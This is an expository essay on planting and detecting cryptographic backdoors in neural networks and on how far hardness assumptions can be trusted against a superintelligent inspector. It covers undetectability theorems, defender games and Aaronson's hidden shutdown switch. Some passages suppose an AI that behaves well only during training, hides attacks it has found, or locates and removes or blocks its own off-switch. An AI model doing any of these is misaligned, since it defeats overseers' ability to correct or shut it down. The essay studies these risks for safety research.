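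Replacing Q with a new point helps only if nobody keeps the new point's key. The network equipment maker Juniper Networks used its own Q, and *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) does not establish whether anyone held the key to it. An intruder later put a different Q in the code by changing a few constants, and Juniper disclosed the unauthorised code in December 2015. With the matching key, the intruder could decrypt customers' traffic, as anyone holding the key to Juniper's Q could have done before the change.

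In the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study, a client could generate the random first layer itself and have the supplier train only the rest. It could also add noise to a finished network. In the example with a million inputs, random noise of 1 per cent on each first-layer weight moves each output along the planter's pattern by about 10. The best known efficient algorithm already finds patterns with shifts of about that size, ignoring constants, so the planter would lose its advantage. The client might have to retrain the later layers slightly. It would never learn whether there had been a backdoor, so a bank could get a safe model this way but not the evidence to sue its supplier.

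### A game that an unlimited defender wins

For another kind of backdoor, unlimited computing power is decisive. Christiano and colleagues prove this for a game between an attacker and a defender, played with a known class of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses an original function from the class and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance draws one input from that distribution to be the trigger.
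3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer from the original on the trigger, but may differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must say which.

The unlimited defender's success depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For a neural network, this is similar to the number of adjustable weights, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's explanation of the result. The defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to the VC dimension times ε, so the defender almost always wins if ε is far below one over the VC dimension.

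To win, the defender draws a random sample of inputs, records the suspect function's answers and learns a rule that fits them. It uses the rule to predict the answer on the input it received. It repeats this many times with fresh samples and reports a trigger if the majority prediction differs from the suspect function's answer. Each sample must be large enough to learn from but small enough that it usually contains no altered inputs.

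Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes at most one answer in a million. The defender can use samples of about 200,000 inputs, and the proof guarantees it at least a 98.5 per cent chance of winning. If the backdoor can change up to one answer in 10,000, the samples must shrink to about 2,000, and the proof no longer guarantees that the defender will do better than guessing.

This strategy can take exponential time. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against circuits of moderate size, even when the backdoor changes only one answer. In the proof, the original function's answers look random to anyone without a key, so an efficient defender can't predict the correct answer and notice that it was changed. Obfuscation hides the code that treats the trigger differently. An inspector able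 to break these tools might therefore do better than today's efficient defenders.

An efficient defender can sometimes win by examining how a function works. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, all inputs are equally likely, and the backdoor changes at most one answer in 2⁴⁰. The trigger must then reach a leaf at least 20 questions deep in either the original tree or the backdoored one, because otherwise the two trees would disagree on too many inputs. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in the original tree less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The defender can therefore follow the single input it received through the tree and report a trigger if the path takes 20 questions or more. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence and hope that similar ones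 exist for richer models.

The 2024 theorem is compatible with the 2026 one. In the 2024 game, the original function and the backdoored one give different answers on the trigger, and an unlimited defender can work out the original's answer. In the networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, a planted pattern is not abnormal. The defender in the game also judges a particular input, whereas the inspector in the 2026 theorem must judge the whole model.

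The defender's victory also depends on the trigger being chosen at random. Someone planting a real backdoor can choose the trigger, as in Aaronson's example of ROSEBUD456. They could take two functions that differ on one input and treat either as the original and the other as the backdoored version. ARC points out that a defender could then generally do no better than guess. More computing power would not help, because nothing in the two functions indicates which answer the client was supposed to get.

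In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well during training and badly once it notices signs that training is over. ARC sees the same difficulty in applying the theorem to this case, because nobody picks those signs at random. But an inspector may know how the model was made, and that can be enough to recognise the trigger. In the obfuscation proof, for example, a defender who had the original function's key could do so easily.

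### Limits of the statistical guarantee

The 2026 theorem does not cover most networks in use, because it requires the first layer to stay unchanged during training, and training usually changes it. The theorem also requires that the later layers not compress their data, because compression would bring some distant points together. This usually rules out a classifier that reduces its data to ten scores, one for each category. For their demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues instead trained a network that turns each image into a list of numbers for comparison with other images.

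The planter's power is also narrow. The key makes two inputs produce nearly the same output, so it cannot turn a particular applicant's refusal into an approval or shut a model down. The altered input is always the original plus some multiple of the same random pattern, which looks like noise in an image. The planter cannot use this pattern to make one person's face match another's. As with one of the 2022 backdoors, anyone who obtains both the original and the altered input can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

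The demonstration used small pictures of clothing, and the network's first layer reduced 784 numbers to 256. The network was useful, since a simple classifier applied to its output was right about 89 per cent of the time, compared with at most 84 per cent for purely linear models. The outputs for a picture of a boot and an altered copy were also closer together than the outputs for that picture and one of another boot. But √(m/n) is about 0.57 at this size, which would allow an inspector a large advantage. The factor 2 to the power n/m is only about 8, and dividing it by √(nm), about 450, gives a strength far below 1. The theorem therefore guarantees the planter neither concealment nor exclusive power here. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the actual distance for later work.

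Bogdanov and colleagues also tested much stronger backdoors in a single layer with 100 inputs. With 10 outputs, the planted pattern produced a combined shift of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the smallest that any of three search algorithms found was 0.03. A standard statistical test found nothing unusual in the weights of a similar layer with 30 outputs. But the probability that an honest layer would contain a pattern this good is less than 10⁻⁶⁰, so an unlimited inspector who found one would have almost conclusive proof that it was planted. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that such backdoors are no longer statistically hidden, but think it plausible that efficient tests would still miss them. That is again a claim about hardness, which a superintelligent inspector might prove wrong.

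In larger networks, the planter has to balance hiding the backdoor against keeping its power exclusive. The lattice problems that keep outsiders from finding patterns become harder as m grows. They may be too easy in practice at m = 100, but at m = 1,000 the planter needs 10 million inputs to keep the distance at 0.01.

The proof also allows weights with as many bits as the construction needs. For the weights to cancel to one part in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, each would need roughly 10,000 bits, while most networks store a weight in 32 bits or fewer. The theorem does not establish how strong the backdoor would be in a network with weights of ordinary precision.

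## How confidence in a hardness assumption is earned

The first two views share the premise that nobody has proved the hardness assumptions, but differ on how much reason there is to believe them. This question also matters for the third view, because a statistically hidden backdoor gives its planter exclusive power only if lattice problems are hard. Some of the usual grounds for belief are theorems, which apply to an inspector of any ability. Others are records of past attackers' failures, which may be weak evidence about what a far more capable inspector could do.

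### Reductions

In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an encryption scheme based on the knapsack problem, finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. The general problem is NP-complete, but the lists the scheme generated were easy, and Adi Shamir broke the scheme in 1982. A reduction from the worst case to the average case rules out this kind of failure.

The discrete logarithm problem is the simplest example. Given a prime p, a suitable base g and a number h, the task is to find the power x for which gˣ leaves remainder h when divided by p. Suppose a method works for only 1 per cent of the values of h. Anyone with this method can multiply a difficult h by gʳ, for a random r, which gives a random value whose logarithm is x + r. After about a hundred tries, they will probably reach a value the method can solve, and subtracting r then gives x. So for any given p and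 g, a method that works on 1 per cent of instances can be made to work on all of them.

Miklós Ajtai found a similar argument in 1996 that covers every lattice. The solver starts with any lattice and some fairly short vectors in it, then generates random points, blurred enough that their positions relative to the lattice look uniformly random. These positions form a random instance of another problem. A solution combines the points, with small whole-number coefficients, into a lattice vector shorter than the starting ones. Repeating the process makes the vectors nearly as short as possible. The reductions for LWE and CLWE also produce shorter vectors each round, but they use a quantum computer for part of the round.

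Even a superintelligent inspector therefore cannot find a knapsack-style weakness in CLWE without also being able to solve lattice problems for the hardest lattices. But the reduction gives no reason to think that these problems are hard for any lattice. It lets us rely on the hardness of older problems that more people have tried to solve, instead of a recent one, and the evidence that the older problems are hard is still that those people failed.

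The reduction may also run the CLWE solver too many times to give a useful guarantee at practical sizes. Suppose it runs the solver n¹⁰ times. At n = 1,000 that is 10³⁰ runs, or about 2¹⁰⁰. If the hardest lattices take 2¹²⁸ steps, it follows only that CLWE takes at least about 2²⁸ steps, which a laptop can manage in a second. This loss of security has been central to the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes's critique of "provable security" since 2004. In 2016 they and two colleagues examined Regev's reduction for LWE and concluded that it gives no meaningful assurance at the sizes people use. Designers instead set key sizes by the best known attack, so the theorem supports only their choice of problem.

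### Simple statements that someone could refute

Moni Naor proposed in 2003 that cryptographers classify assumptions by how easily someone could show them false. The best kind comes with a public challenge that anyone who can break the assumption can solve, with a solution that anyone can quickly check. For factoring, the challenge is to factor the product of two large primes.

The assumption behind the CLWE backdoor also allows such a test. In each round, a referee flips a coin to decide whether to give the inspector pure noise or CLWE samples, and the inspector says which it received. An inspector with an advantage of 0.1 would be right about 5,500 times in 10,000 rounds, which is ten standard deviations better than guessing.

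A referee may be unable to efficiently check a claimed attack on indistinguishability obfuscation. The security guarantee covers only pairs of programs that agree on every input, and checking that an attacker's two programs do so might take exponential time. Jain, Lin and Sahai's construction was important partly because it bases security on four assumptions that a referee can test. However, the proof requires attacks on each assumption to take at least subexponential time, so even a quasi-polynomial attack on one of them would invalidate the proof.

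Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai argued in a 2016 position paper that an assumption should make sense without reference to the scheme it supports. Otherwise, researchers can prove a scheme secure by assuming something close to its security. Koblitz and Menezes had made a similar complaint about tailor-made assumptions. Some signature schemes, for example, rely on a problem in which the attacker receives g raised to the powers x, x², x³ and so on, where x is secret. In 2006 Jung Hee Cheon showed that these extra values can make x easier to find. In a group of about 2¹⁶⁰ elements, an attacker with 2⁴⁰ such values could need about 2⁶⁰ steps instead of 2⁸⁰ in favourable cases.

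Stating an assumption simply makes failed attacks on it more informative, because attackers know what to aim at and everyone can recognise success, although it does not make the problem any harder. The lack of a successful attack is informative only if those who can win the challenge enter it. An inspector that can find backdoors may gain more by keeping quiet while those who plant them continue to rely on the assumption, so an unclaimed prize is poor evidence about what such an inspector can do.

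### Proofs against particular methods

Researchers can sometimes prove that a whole class of methods fails. One such class is statistical-query algorithms, which Michael Kearns introduced in 1993. These algorithms can query the average of a function over the data, to within a small error, but cannot access individual samples. Many standard machine-learning methods work this way or could easily be adapted to do so.

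Suppose each sample is a random string of 100 bits, with a label that says whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions is odd or even. Labels based on any wrong set of positions match the true labels exactly half the time, so averages give almost no information about the secret positions. Kearns proved that a statistical-query algorithm needs exponentially many queries to solve this problem. But each sample is also a linear equation with 100 unknowns, and slightly more than 100 samples are usually enough to solve for the secret positions by school algebra, in about a million steps. The problem is therefore easy for algorithms that aren't limited to statistical queries.

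Something similar happened with a close relative of the CLWE backdoor. Its data lie in hidden layers, like the pancakes of CLWE, and earlier proofs had suggested that even sum-of-squares, a powerful general optimisation method, would need many more samples than dimensions. In 2021 Ilias Zadik and three colleagues showed that if the layers are perfectly thin, one more sample than the number of dimensions is enough. That many samples always satisfy a linear relation, which the solver can compute. The samples' layer numbers are small whole numbers that satisfy the same relation, and a 1982 method for shortening lattice vectors can find them. The attack fails on CLWE because its layers have some thickness.

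A more capable inspector is more likely to think of a method outside the class that a theorem covers. The planted-clique assumption is the most vulnerable to this because it has no worst-case reduction, so confidence in it depends heavily on such theorems.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In a 1995 paper, Impagliazzo describes five worlds, including Minicrypt, that are consistent with what mathematicians have proved. He imagines a schoolteacher who wants to embarrass the young Carl Friedrich Gauss by setting problems Gauss cannot solve and then presenting the answers. The teacher is in the same position as a planter facing a much cleverer inspector.

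| World | What the teacher can do | Backdoor theorems whose assumptions could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Nothing, because Gauss can solve any problem whose answer is easy to check | None |
| Heuristica | Find a hard problem, but only with about as much work as Gauss needs to solve it | None |
| Pessiland | Set hard problems easily, but without knowing the answers | None |
| Minicrypt | Set hard problems and know the answers | Signatures, perhaps planted clique |
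| Cryptomania | Also agree on a secret with another pupil while Gauss listens | All four |

Bogdanov and colleagues proved a statistical limit on detection that holds in all five worlds. According to AI Frontiers, cryptographers and complexity theorists broadly agree that the first three worlds are unlikely.

A proof that P ≠ NP would eliminate at most Algorithmica, because it concerns only the hardest instances, as Kalavasis and colleagues pointed out. It might still be impossible to generate hard instances efficiently (Heuristica), or to generate them together with their answers (Pessiland). A one-way function requires that both be possible, since anyone who picks an input and publishes the output has set a hard problem and knows its answer.

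The lattice reductions show that random instances are hard if the underlying lattice problem is hard for some lattices, but that problem could be easy for every lattice even if P ≠ NP. The CLWE theorem concerns approximation factors larger than √n. Dorit Aharonov and Regev showed in 2005 that at such factors there are short, checkable proofs both that a lattice has a very short vector and that it has none. A problem with this property cannot be NP-complete unless NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

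P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, treats it as unsettled on 3 December. A day later the investor Martin Shkreli spread a false claim about a different question, P = BQP, which asks whether ordinary computers can efficiently do everything quantum computers can. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* reports that OpenAI's Mark Chen had to deny that there was a proof.

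A proof that P = NP might not help an inspector immediately either. The security executive Jameson Lopp notes in CryptoPotato's *Cryptographers Call AI-Encryption Break Claims Overhyped* that the algorithm could be too slow to run. An algorithm that takes n¹³ steps, for example, would need 2¹³⁰ steps at n = 1,024. But researchers often lower such exponents. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, quoted in Ivezic's (2026) *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems*, gives the example of testing whether a number is prime, where the exponent for one type of algorithm fell from 12 to 10.5 and then to 6.

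### Many candidates for a one-way function

People trust one-way functions more than public-key encryption because there are so many unrelated candidates for one-way functions. Multiplying the candidates' chances of failure can exaggerate this benefit, because they could all fail for the same reason. If ten candidates each had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail would be one in ten billion. But if there is also a 1 per cent chance that no one-way functions exist, the chance that all ten fail is about 1 per cent, however many more candidates researchers add.

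Better evidence would have to address that common cause. In 1985, Leonid Levin described a function that is one-way if any function is, but it was too artificial to teach anyone much. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* reports that Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass have since found a natural problem that plays the same role. It concerns the Kolmogorov complexity of a string, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a thousand 9s, but most random strings have no program much shorter than themselves. No algorithm can compute this length for every string, but if only programs that finish within a set time count, an algorithm can find it slowly by trying them all.

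Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if this time-limited complexity is hard to compute for a significant fraction of strings. The proof has two directions:

- Take a function whose input is a program and its length, and whose output is that length together with whatever the program prints in the allowed time. Someone who could invert it could ask for a program of length 1 that prints a given string, then one of length 2, and so on. The first success would reveal the string's complexity. So if the complexity is hard to compute, this function is hard to invert.
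- If a one-way function exists, so does a pseudorandom generator. Each of its long outputs has a short program, made up of the generator and its seed. Someone who could compute the complexity would notice this and could tell the outputs from random strings, which a secure generator does not allow.

An inspector that could break every one-way function could find, for almost any string, the shortest fast program that outputs it. That ability is much more general than spotting an overlooked symmetry in one kind of lattice, which is a good reason to think the signature theorem's assumption is safer than the others.

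It does not show that any particular candidate is safe, and a planter has to choose one. CIRG advises users of encryption to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker has to break them all. Ivezic points out that this helps only if the schemes do not fail together. Pairing a lattice scheme with an elliptic-curve scheme adds no protection against a quantum attack on lattices, because the same quantum computer could also break the elliptic-curve scheme. A superintelligent inspector might also be able to break several schemes that people consider unrelated.

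### What survival proves

Mathematicians tried for more than three centuries to break the Vigenère cipher. According to Quanta Magazine, Friedrich Kasiski, a German infantry officer, published a way to do it in 1863. Few people noticed his book, and Lewis Carroll still called the cipher unbreakable in 1868.

Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that confidence should come from withstanding rigorous scrutiny, not from the absence of attacks. Bayes' rule shows how much scrutiny should raise confidence. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 hardness assumptions are false because a fast attack exists. If one attempt is made on each assumption, with a 50 per cent chance of finding an attack that exists, the attempts will expose 50 false assumptions on average. Of the 950 that survive, 50 are false, so the chance that an assumption is false falls from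 10 per cent to about 5.3 per cent. In general, if p is the prior chance that a fast attack exists and d is the chance that an attempt would find it, a failed attempt lowers p to p(1 − d)/(1 − pd).

| Chance that an attempt finds an existing break | False assumptions among the survivors | Chance that a survivor is false |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 of 995 | 9.5% |
| 50% | 50 of 950 | 5.3% |
| 65% | 35 of 935 | 3.7% |
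| 86% | 14 of 914 | 1.5% |

The last two rows use results from CryptanalysisBench, a test of how well AI models break ciphers. In *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), Schneier reports that models broke between 65 and 86 per cent of the schemes with known practical breaks. These rates probably overstate the chance that a model would break an unbroken assumption, because people had already found those breaks and the models may have read about some of them in training.

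Attempts to break an assumption are not independent, because attackers read the same papers and try the same ideas. If they were independent, and each had a 50 per cent chance of breaking a false assumption, ten failures would reduce the probability that the assumption is false from 10 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. But suppose that 50 of the 100 false assumptions can be broken only with an idea that no human will ever have. However long people tried, the probability would never drop below 50 in 950, or 5.3 per cent. Human failure is therefore good evidence that an assumption is safe from people, but much weaker evidence that it is safe from a superintelligence.

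An AI's failure to break an assumption can lower the figure below this floor only if the AI has ideas that people lack. If it would find 80 per cent of the breaks beyond human reach, its failure leaves 10 false assumptions among 910, or 1.1 per cent. The HAWK attack shows that AI models can find something expert reviewers missed, so their failures are also some evidence of hardness. Aumasson (2026) suggests in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that Mythos's failure to find a stronger attack on AES may be more significant than the attack it found. For an inspector much more capable than Mythos, the figure would still have a floor, set by the breaks that Mythos could never find.

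The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), says that AI has become good at breaking ciphers at almost the best possible time, because the world is still choosing its post-quantum schemes. He says that in the best case the problems that survive will deserve real confidence, though he allows that AI might undermine all of them or that the world might be Minicrypt. The timing does not help a planter who has already delivered a model.

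### Two false alarms

The lattice algorithm that Yilei Chen announced in 2024 had a mistake in its ninth step, where Chen assumed that a wave function was periodic when it was not. Schneier (2024) explains the mistake in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*.

At the panel that TechTarget covered shortly afterwards, Shamir said that nobody yet knew whether the error could be repaired. Craig Gentry was more optimistic because the attack did not work and the field was back where it had started. Rabin was troubled that the error had taken eight days to find, and wanted more testing.

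Gentry's reaction is right about the attack itself, because one failed attempt by one person has only a small chance of finding a break and so should change confidence little. Rabin was concerned about the strength of the earlier scrutiny. If the world's experts needed eight days to see that a written argument was wrong, they may understand the problem less well than others had assumed. Suppose someone believed that past attempts had a 50 per cent chance of finding a break if one existed, and now lowers that figure to 30 per cent. Their estimate of the chance that a break exists then rises from 5.3 to 7.2 per cent, although nobody has discovered a new attack.

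Daniel Simon's draft of 31 July 2026 also came from a serious source, since his 1994 algorithm had inspired Shor's. The draft concerned the dihedral coset problem, in which each sample is a quantum state combining the pairs (0, x) and (1, x + d). The task is to find d, which stays the same across samples, while x is random and changes each time. Regev showed in 2004 that a fast solution would also give a way to find short lattice vectors. Reductions like this one add to the risk for a planter because they give attackers another possible way to solve lattice problems.

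Regev had also outlined a way to solve the coset problem, in which each sample gets a random label and the solver adds up labels. One step required a fast method for solving a hard type of knapsack problem, and nobody has one. Simon tried to avoid needing one by splitting the samples into small groups and keeping only the leading digits of each group's sum.

Within ten days the cryptographer Daniel Apon had found a gap in one of the draft's central lemmas, tried to repair it and concluded that the lemma was false. On 15 August Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry published a stronger result. They showed that the draft's algorithm uses only about the first third of each label, and proved that any algorithm of Regev's type that discards so much can detect the last bit of d with an advantage of at most about 2^(−n/3), ignoring polynomial factors. No amount of intelligence could make the approach work,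 because the information it needs has been discarded. They also released computer-checkable code for the proof. Ragavan had earlier supplied part of the reasoning for the draft's claims about lattices.

*AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert*, an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever from that month, describes about a week of alarm. Ivezic concluded that the assumptions behind the standard lattice schemes had the same standing as on 30 July. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence, and if anything slightly cautious, because a theorem that rules out a whole approach is stronger evidence than one failed attempt. Yet by the end of November Anthropic had disclosed its quasi-polynomial attack on structured lattices, which must have been possible all along, and refuting one attack had provided almost no evidence about others.

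### Failures that nobody publishes

In an article of 20 November 2026, Chris Peikert, a lattice cryptographer and member of CIRG, asked AI companies to publish their failed attacks as well as their successful ones. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* quotes his warning that uncertainty about what the models can do might prompt "needless moves away from" sound schemes. CIRG later made a similar request, which Mowshowitz reproduces, asking the companies to say what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break, and how much effort they had spent on each. Without knowing the effort spent, readers cannot tell whether a failure belongs in the 5 per cent row of the table or the 50 per cent row.

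The absence of a published break is hard to interpret. If a company attacks half of the 1,000 assumptions in the earlier example, has a 50 per cent chance of finding any break that exists, and publishes nothing, then for outsiders the chance that any given assumption is false stays at 10 per cent. If the company publishes only its failures, it will list 475 assumptions, and the chance that any one of them is false falls to 5.3 per cent. The other 525 are the 500 it never attacked and the 25 it secretly broke. The chance that any one of these is false rises to about 14 per cent, so publishing the failures also gives outsiders some information about the secret breaks.

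In October 2026, *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) noted that a list of 376 papers that OpenAI had released included none on cryptography. This could have meant that OpenAI's models had made no progress, that nobody had tried, or that the company was withholding results. According to an Axios article that interstice (2026) reposted as *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, AI companies had been in private talks with the US government since the summer, and Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had reported much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The lack of published results therefore did not mean that the models had failed to make progress.

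Peikert had also asked the companies to give academic cryptographers their strongest models and enough computing time to test them. In their December statement, OpenAI and Anthropic instead said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Axios reports that the government had asked the companies to pause their own work in this area, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. If they did, some of the most capable attackers have stopped trying, so an assumption's survival is weaker evidence for it than it appears.

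## When planter and inspector differ in mathematical insight

Mathematical insight helps an inspector against a hardness assumption only if the assumption is false. If it is false, a backdoor that relies on it stays hidden only until the inspector learns of a fast attack. A planter that cannot tell whether the assumption is true has to judge the risk from the attacks it has tried and its beliefs about the inspector.

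The earlier example of 1,000 assumptions, 100 of them false, roughly shows how much the inspector's ability matters. A planter tries to break them all, finds attacks on 50 of the false ones and discards those. It then picks one of the remaining 950, of which 50 are false.

| The inspector | Remaining assumptions it can break | Chance that it can break the planter's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only attacks that the planter knows | 0 of 950 | 0% |
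| Is as able as the planter but searches independently | 25 of 950 | 2.6% |
| Finds every attack that exists | 50 of 950 | 5.3% |

### A shutdown command hidden from a superintelligence

In Aaronson's off-switch proposal, the planter is the weaker mathematician. People hide the command, and the AI searches for it using mathematics that people may not know. Having chosen the secret gives people enough of an advantage if the underlying problem is hard. If the problem is easy, the last row of the table describes their situation.

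The planters could narrow the gap in mathematical insight by having AI models attack the scheme before they use it. But the most informative attacker would be a model about as capable as the one they want to control, and such a model might have a reason to hide any attack it found. An older model might be easier to trust, but its failure to break the scheme would be weaker evidence about what its successor could do.

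The AI might also find the switch without breaking the cryptography. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Aaronson worried that an AI could notice that part of it seems to compute a pseudorandom function (a keyed function whose outputs look random) and remove that part. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a function. Aaronson knew how to put one in a wrapper around a language model but not how to build it into the weights.

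Filan pointed out that the command must also be inconspicuous, because a filter that rejects strange barcodes will stop a command that looks like one. He suggested using a watermark, a statistical signal in the choice of words that only someone with the key can measure. People could send the command in ordinary-looking text. However, the model would need the key to react to the signal, so an AI reading its own weights might still find the key there.

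### What IBM knew in 1974

The designers of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977, knew more than the people who examined their work. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round uses eight tables, called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. IBM published the tables but not its reasons for choosing them, and many outsiders suspected a trap door. Don Coppersmith, a member of the design team, gave the reasons in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). By 1974 the team knew of an attack called differential cryptanalysis and had chosen the tables to resist it.

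In this attack, the attacker encrypts two messages whose bits differ in known places. Each round combines the same secret key bits with both messages, so the key cancels out of the difference between them. The attacker can follow that difference through the cipher without knowing the key, except at the S-boxes, where the output difference is uncertain. The 64 possible inputs to an S-box form 32 pairs with any given difference. IBM required that no more than eight of these pairs produce the same output difference, so the attacker's best prediction for one S-box is right at most a quarter of the time. Other design rules made a difference spread to more S-boxes, so the attacker had to make many predictions in a row.

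The attacker's best pattern repeats every two rounds and holds with probability 35/8,192, or about 1 in 234. It has to hold six times in a row to cover 12 rounds, which happens about once in 1.6 × 10¹⁴ attempts. The full attack needs roughly that many messages chosen by the attacker. This is fewer than the 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible keys, but an attacker can test keys on its own machines, whereas a machine that holds the secret key has to encrypt the chosen messages. Coppersmith considers the attack infeasible for this reason.

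Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began studying differential cryptanalysis in 1988 and soon published it. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, they broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a PC, and could break versions with up to 15 rounds faster than by trying every key. IBM and the NSA, which had advised IBM on the design of DES, were about 16 years ahead of the published research.

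Outsiders did notice during that time that the tables were unusual. They worked out several of IBM's rules by reverse engineering, according to Coppersmith, but without the attack in mind they could not tell what the rules were for. An inspector who knows less than the planter may therefore see that a feature is deliberate and still be unable to judge whether it is hostile. The undetectability theorems give the planter a stronger guarantee, because under their assumptions an efficient inspector sees nothing unusual.

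A planter with IBM's knowledge could instead have chosen tables that the attack defeats easily. Outsiders could not recognise the strength of the tables IBM chose, and they would have been no better at recognising this weakness. Such a backdoor relies on an idea that the inspector has not had rather than on a hardness assumption, and it stops being safe once somebody else has the idea.

A planter can be far ahead of every living inspector and still overlook an attack that someone finds twenty years later. Despite its lead, IBM's team did not fully protect DES against linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui developed in the early 1990s. This attack needs about a tenth as much text as the differential attack and does not require the attacker to choose the messages. Coppersmith describes a stricter design rule that would have made DES more resistant to it, but recalls that the team used a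 weaker rule, which gave some protection.

### Equal ability

Two AI systems that train a joint successor may be equally good mathematicians. If the planter has failed to break a lattice problem, it can infer that the inspector has probably failed too. This inference is safer the more similar their searches were. If both tried exactly the same ideas, the planter's failure guarantees the inspector's, as in the first row of the table. The second row applies if they searched independently. Even copies of one model can reach different conclusions, as Mythos's work on HAWK showed.

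The inspector shares the planter's doubts about the assumption and learns little from a search that finds nothing. If it begins with a 20 per cent suspicion that the planter inserted a backdoor, and has a 2.6 per cent chance of detecting one that exists, such a search lowers its suspicion only to about 19.6 per cent. Both systems can do this calculation beforehand, so both know that inspection will not settle whether there is a backdoor. They would have to rely on something else, such as making the model safe without finding the backdoor or a penalty severe enough to discourage planting.

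### Combining schemes

A planter who doubts every available scheme can use several at once. A robust combiner turns several candidate schemes into one that is secure if at least one of the candidates is, even if nobody knows which. Cryptographers defined the idea in general terms in 2005. *Robust Combiners and Universal Constructions for Quantum Cryptography* (2023) proves that a combiner exists for one-way state generators, a quantum counterpart of one-way functions.

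The combiner is simple for signatures. The model reacts only to an input that carries a valid signature under each of, say, three schemes. Anyone who forges such an input has forged a signature under every scheme, including whichever one is secure. The proof turns such a forger into an attack on the secure scheme. The attacker generates keys for the other two schemes, runs the forger on all three, and keeps the part of the forgery that belongs to the secure scheme.

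Combining signature schemes has a small flaw. Someone who has seen a genuine trigger and can break one of the schemes may be able to replace that scheme's signature with a different valid one. The result is technically a new trigger, but it authorises only what the old one did.

Combined triggers are also long. A signature under ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, takes at least 2,420 bytes, and one under the hash-based SLH-DSA takes at least 7,856. Together they add about ten kilobytes of random-looking data, more than most loan applications have room for. People who will use a command only once could instead choose a random string for each of several one-way functions and store only the outputs in the model. For two functions, two 32-byte strings would be enough. The strings have to be independent, because if both functions took the same string, anyone who could invert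 one of them might recover the whole command.

Levin's universal one-way function is hard to invert if any one-way function exists. It takes the first k computer programs in order of length, runs each on its own piece of the input for a limited number of steps, and outputs all the results. Inverting the whole function means inverting every piece. If a one-way function exists, some program computes it, and that program is among the first k once k is large enough. The time limit does not exclude slow functions, because it grows with the length of the input. A programmer can attach extra input that the function merely copies, and enough of this padding gives even a slow function time to finish.

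A planter could therefore guard against every error about which function is one-way, without knowing anything about the functions. But if the shortest program for a secure function is 1,000 bits long, around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ other programs come before it on the list, so nobody could run the combined function even once at a size where its security was assured. Practical combiners include only the few candidates that people have thought of, and a superintelligent inspector might break all of those.

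### Combining hiding places

Requiring several signatures makes a command harder to forge but does not hide the signature check. An AI that finds the check in its weights can use the public keys to recognise a genuine command and block it. Combining several methods of concealing the check, or any other backdoor, does not add protection in the same way, because an inspector who recognises any one of them knows that the model has a backdoor.

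If three schemes each have an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, a forger has a 0.0125 per cent chance of being able to break all three. If a planter uses three methods of hiding with the same chances of failure, an inspector has a 14.3 per cent chance of seeing through at least one. A bank's supplier who planted both a CLWE pattern and a planted-clique pattern would therefore be more likely to be caught than one who planted either alone.

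Putting one pattern on top of the other would not help, because the key would stop working. A CLWE key works because the weights lie in thin layers in one direction, and adding an independent set of numbers with a different hidden direction would blur those layers. This kind of combination does work for bit strings, where adding two strings bit by bit, modulo 2, gives a string that looks random if either original does.

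An off-switch is different because the AI already suspects that it has one. It learns little from the presence of extra switches, and it has to find them all to be safe. In the 2022 lecture, Aaronson joked that people might hold seven keys, which the robots would have to track down one by one. Seven commands hidden by seven unrelated methods would be a real hedge if the methods failed independently, but people do not have seven proven methods.

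Obfuscation offers a better way to combine hiding methods. A planter can scramble a program with one obfuscator and then scramble the result with a second, and the combination is secure if either obfuscator is. Suppose two programs behave identically. If the first obfuscator is secure, its outputs for the two programs already look alike to any efficient inspector, and the second obfuscator cannot reveal the difference. If only the second is secure, it receives two programs that still behave identically and makes them look alike, provided the planter has padded them to the same length.

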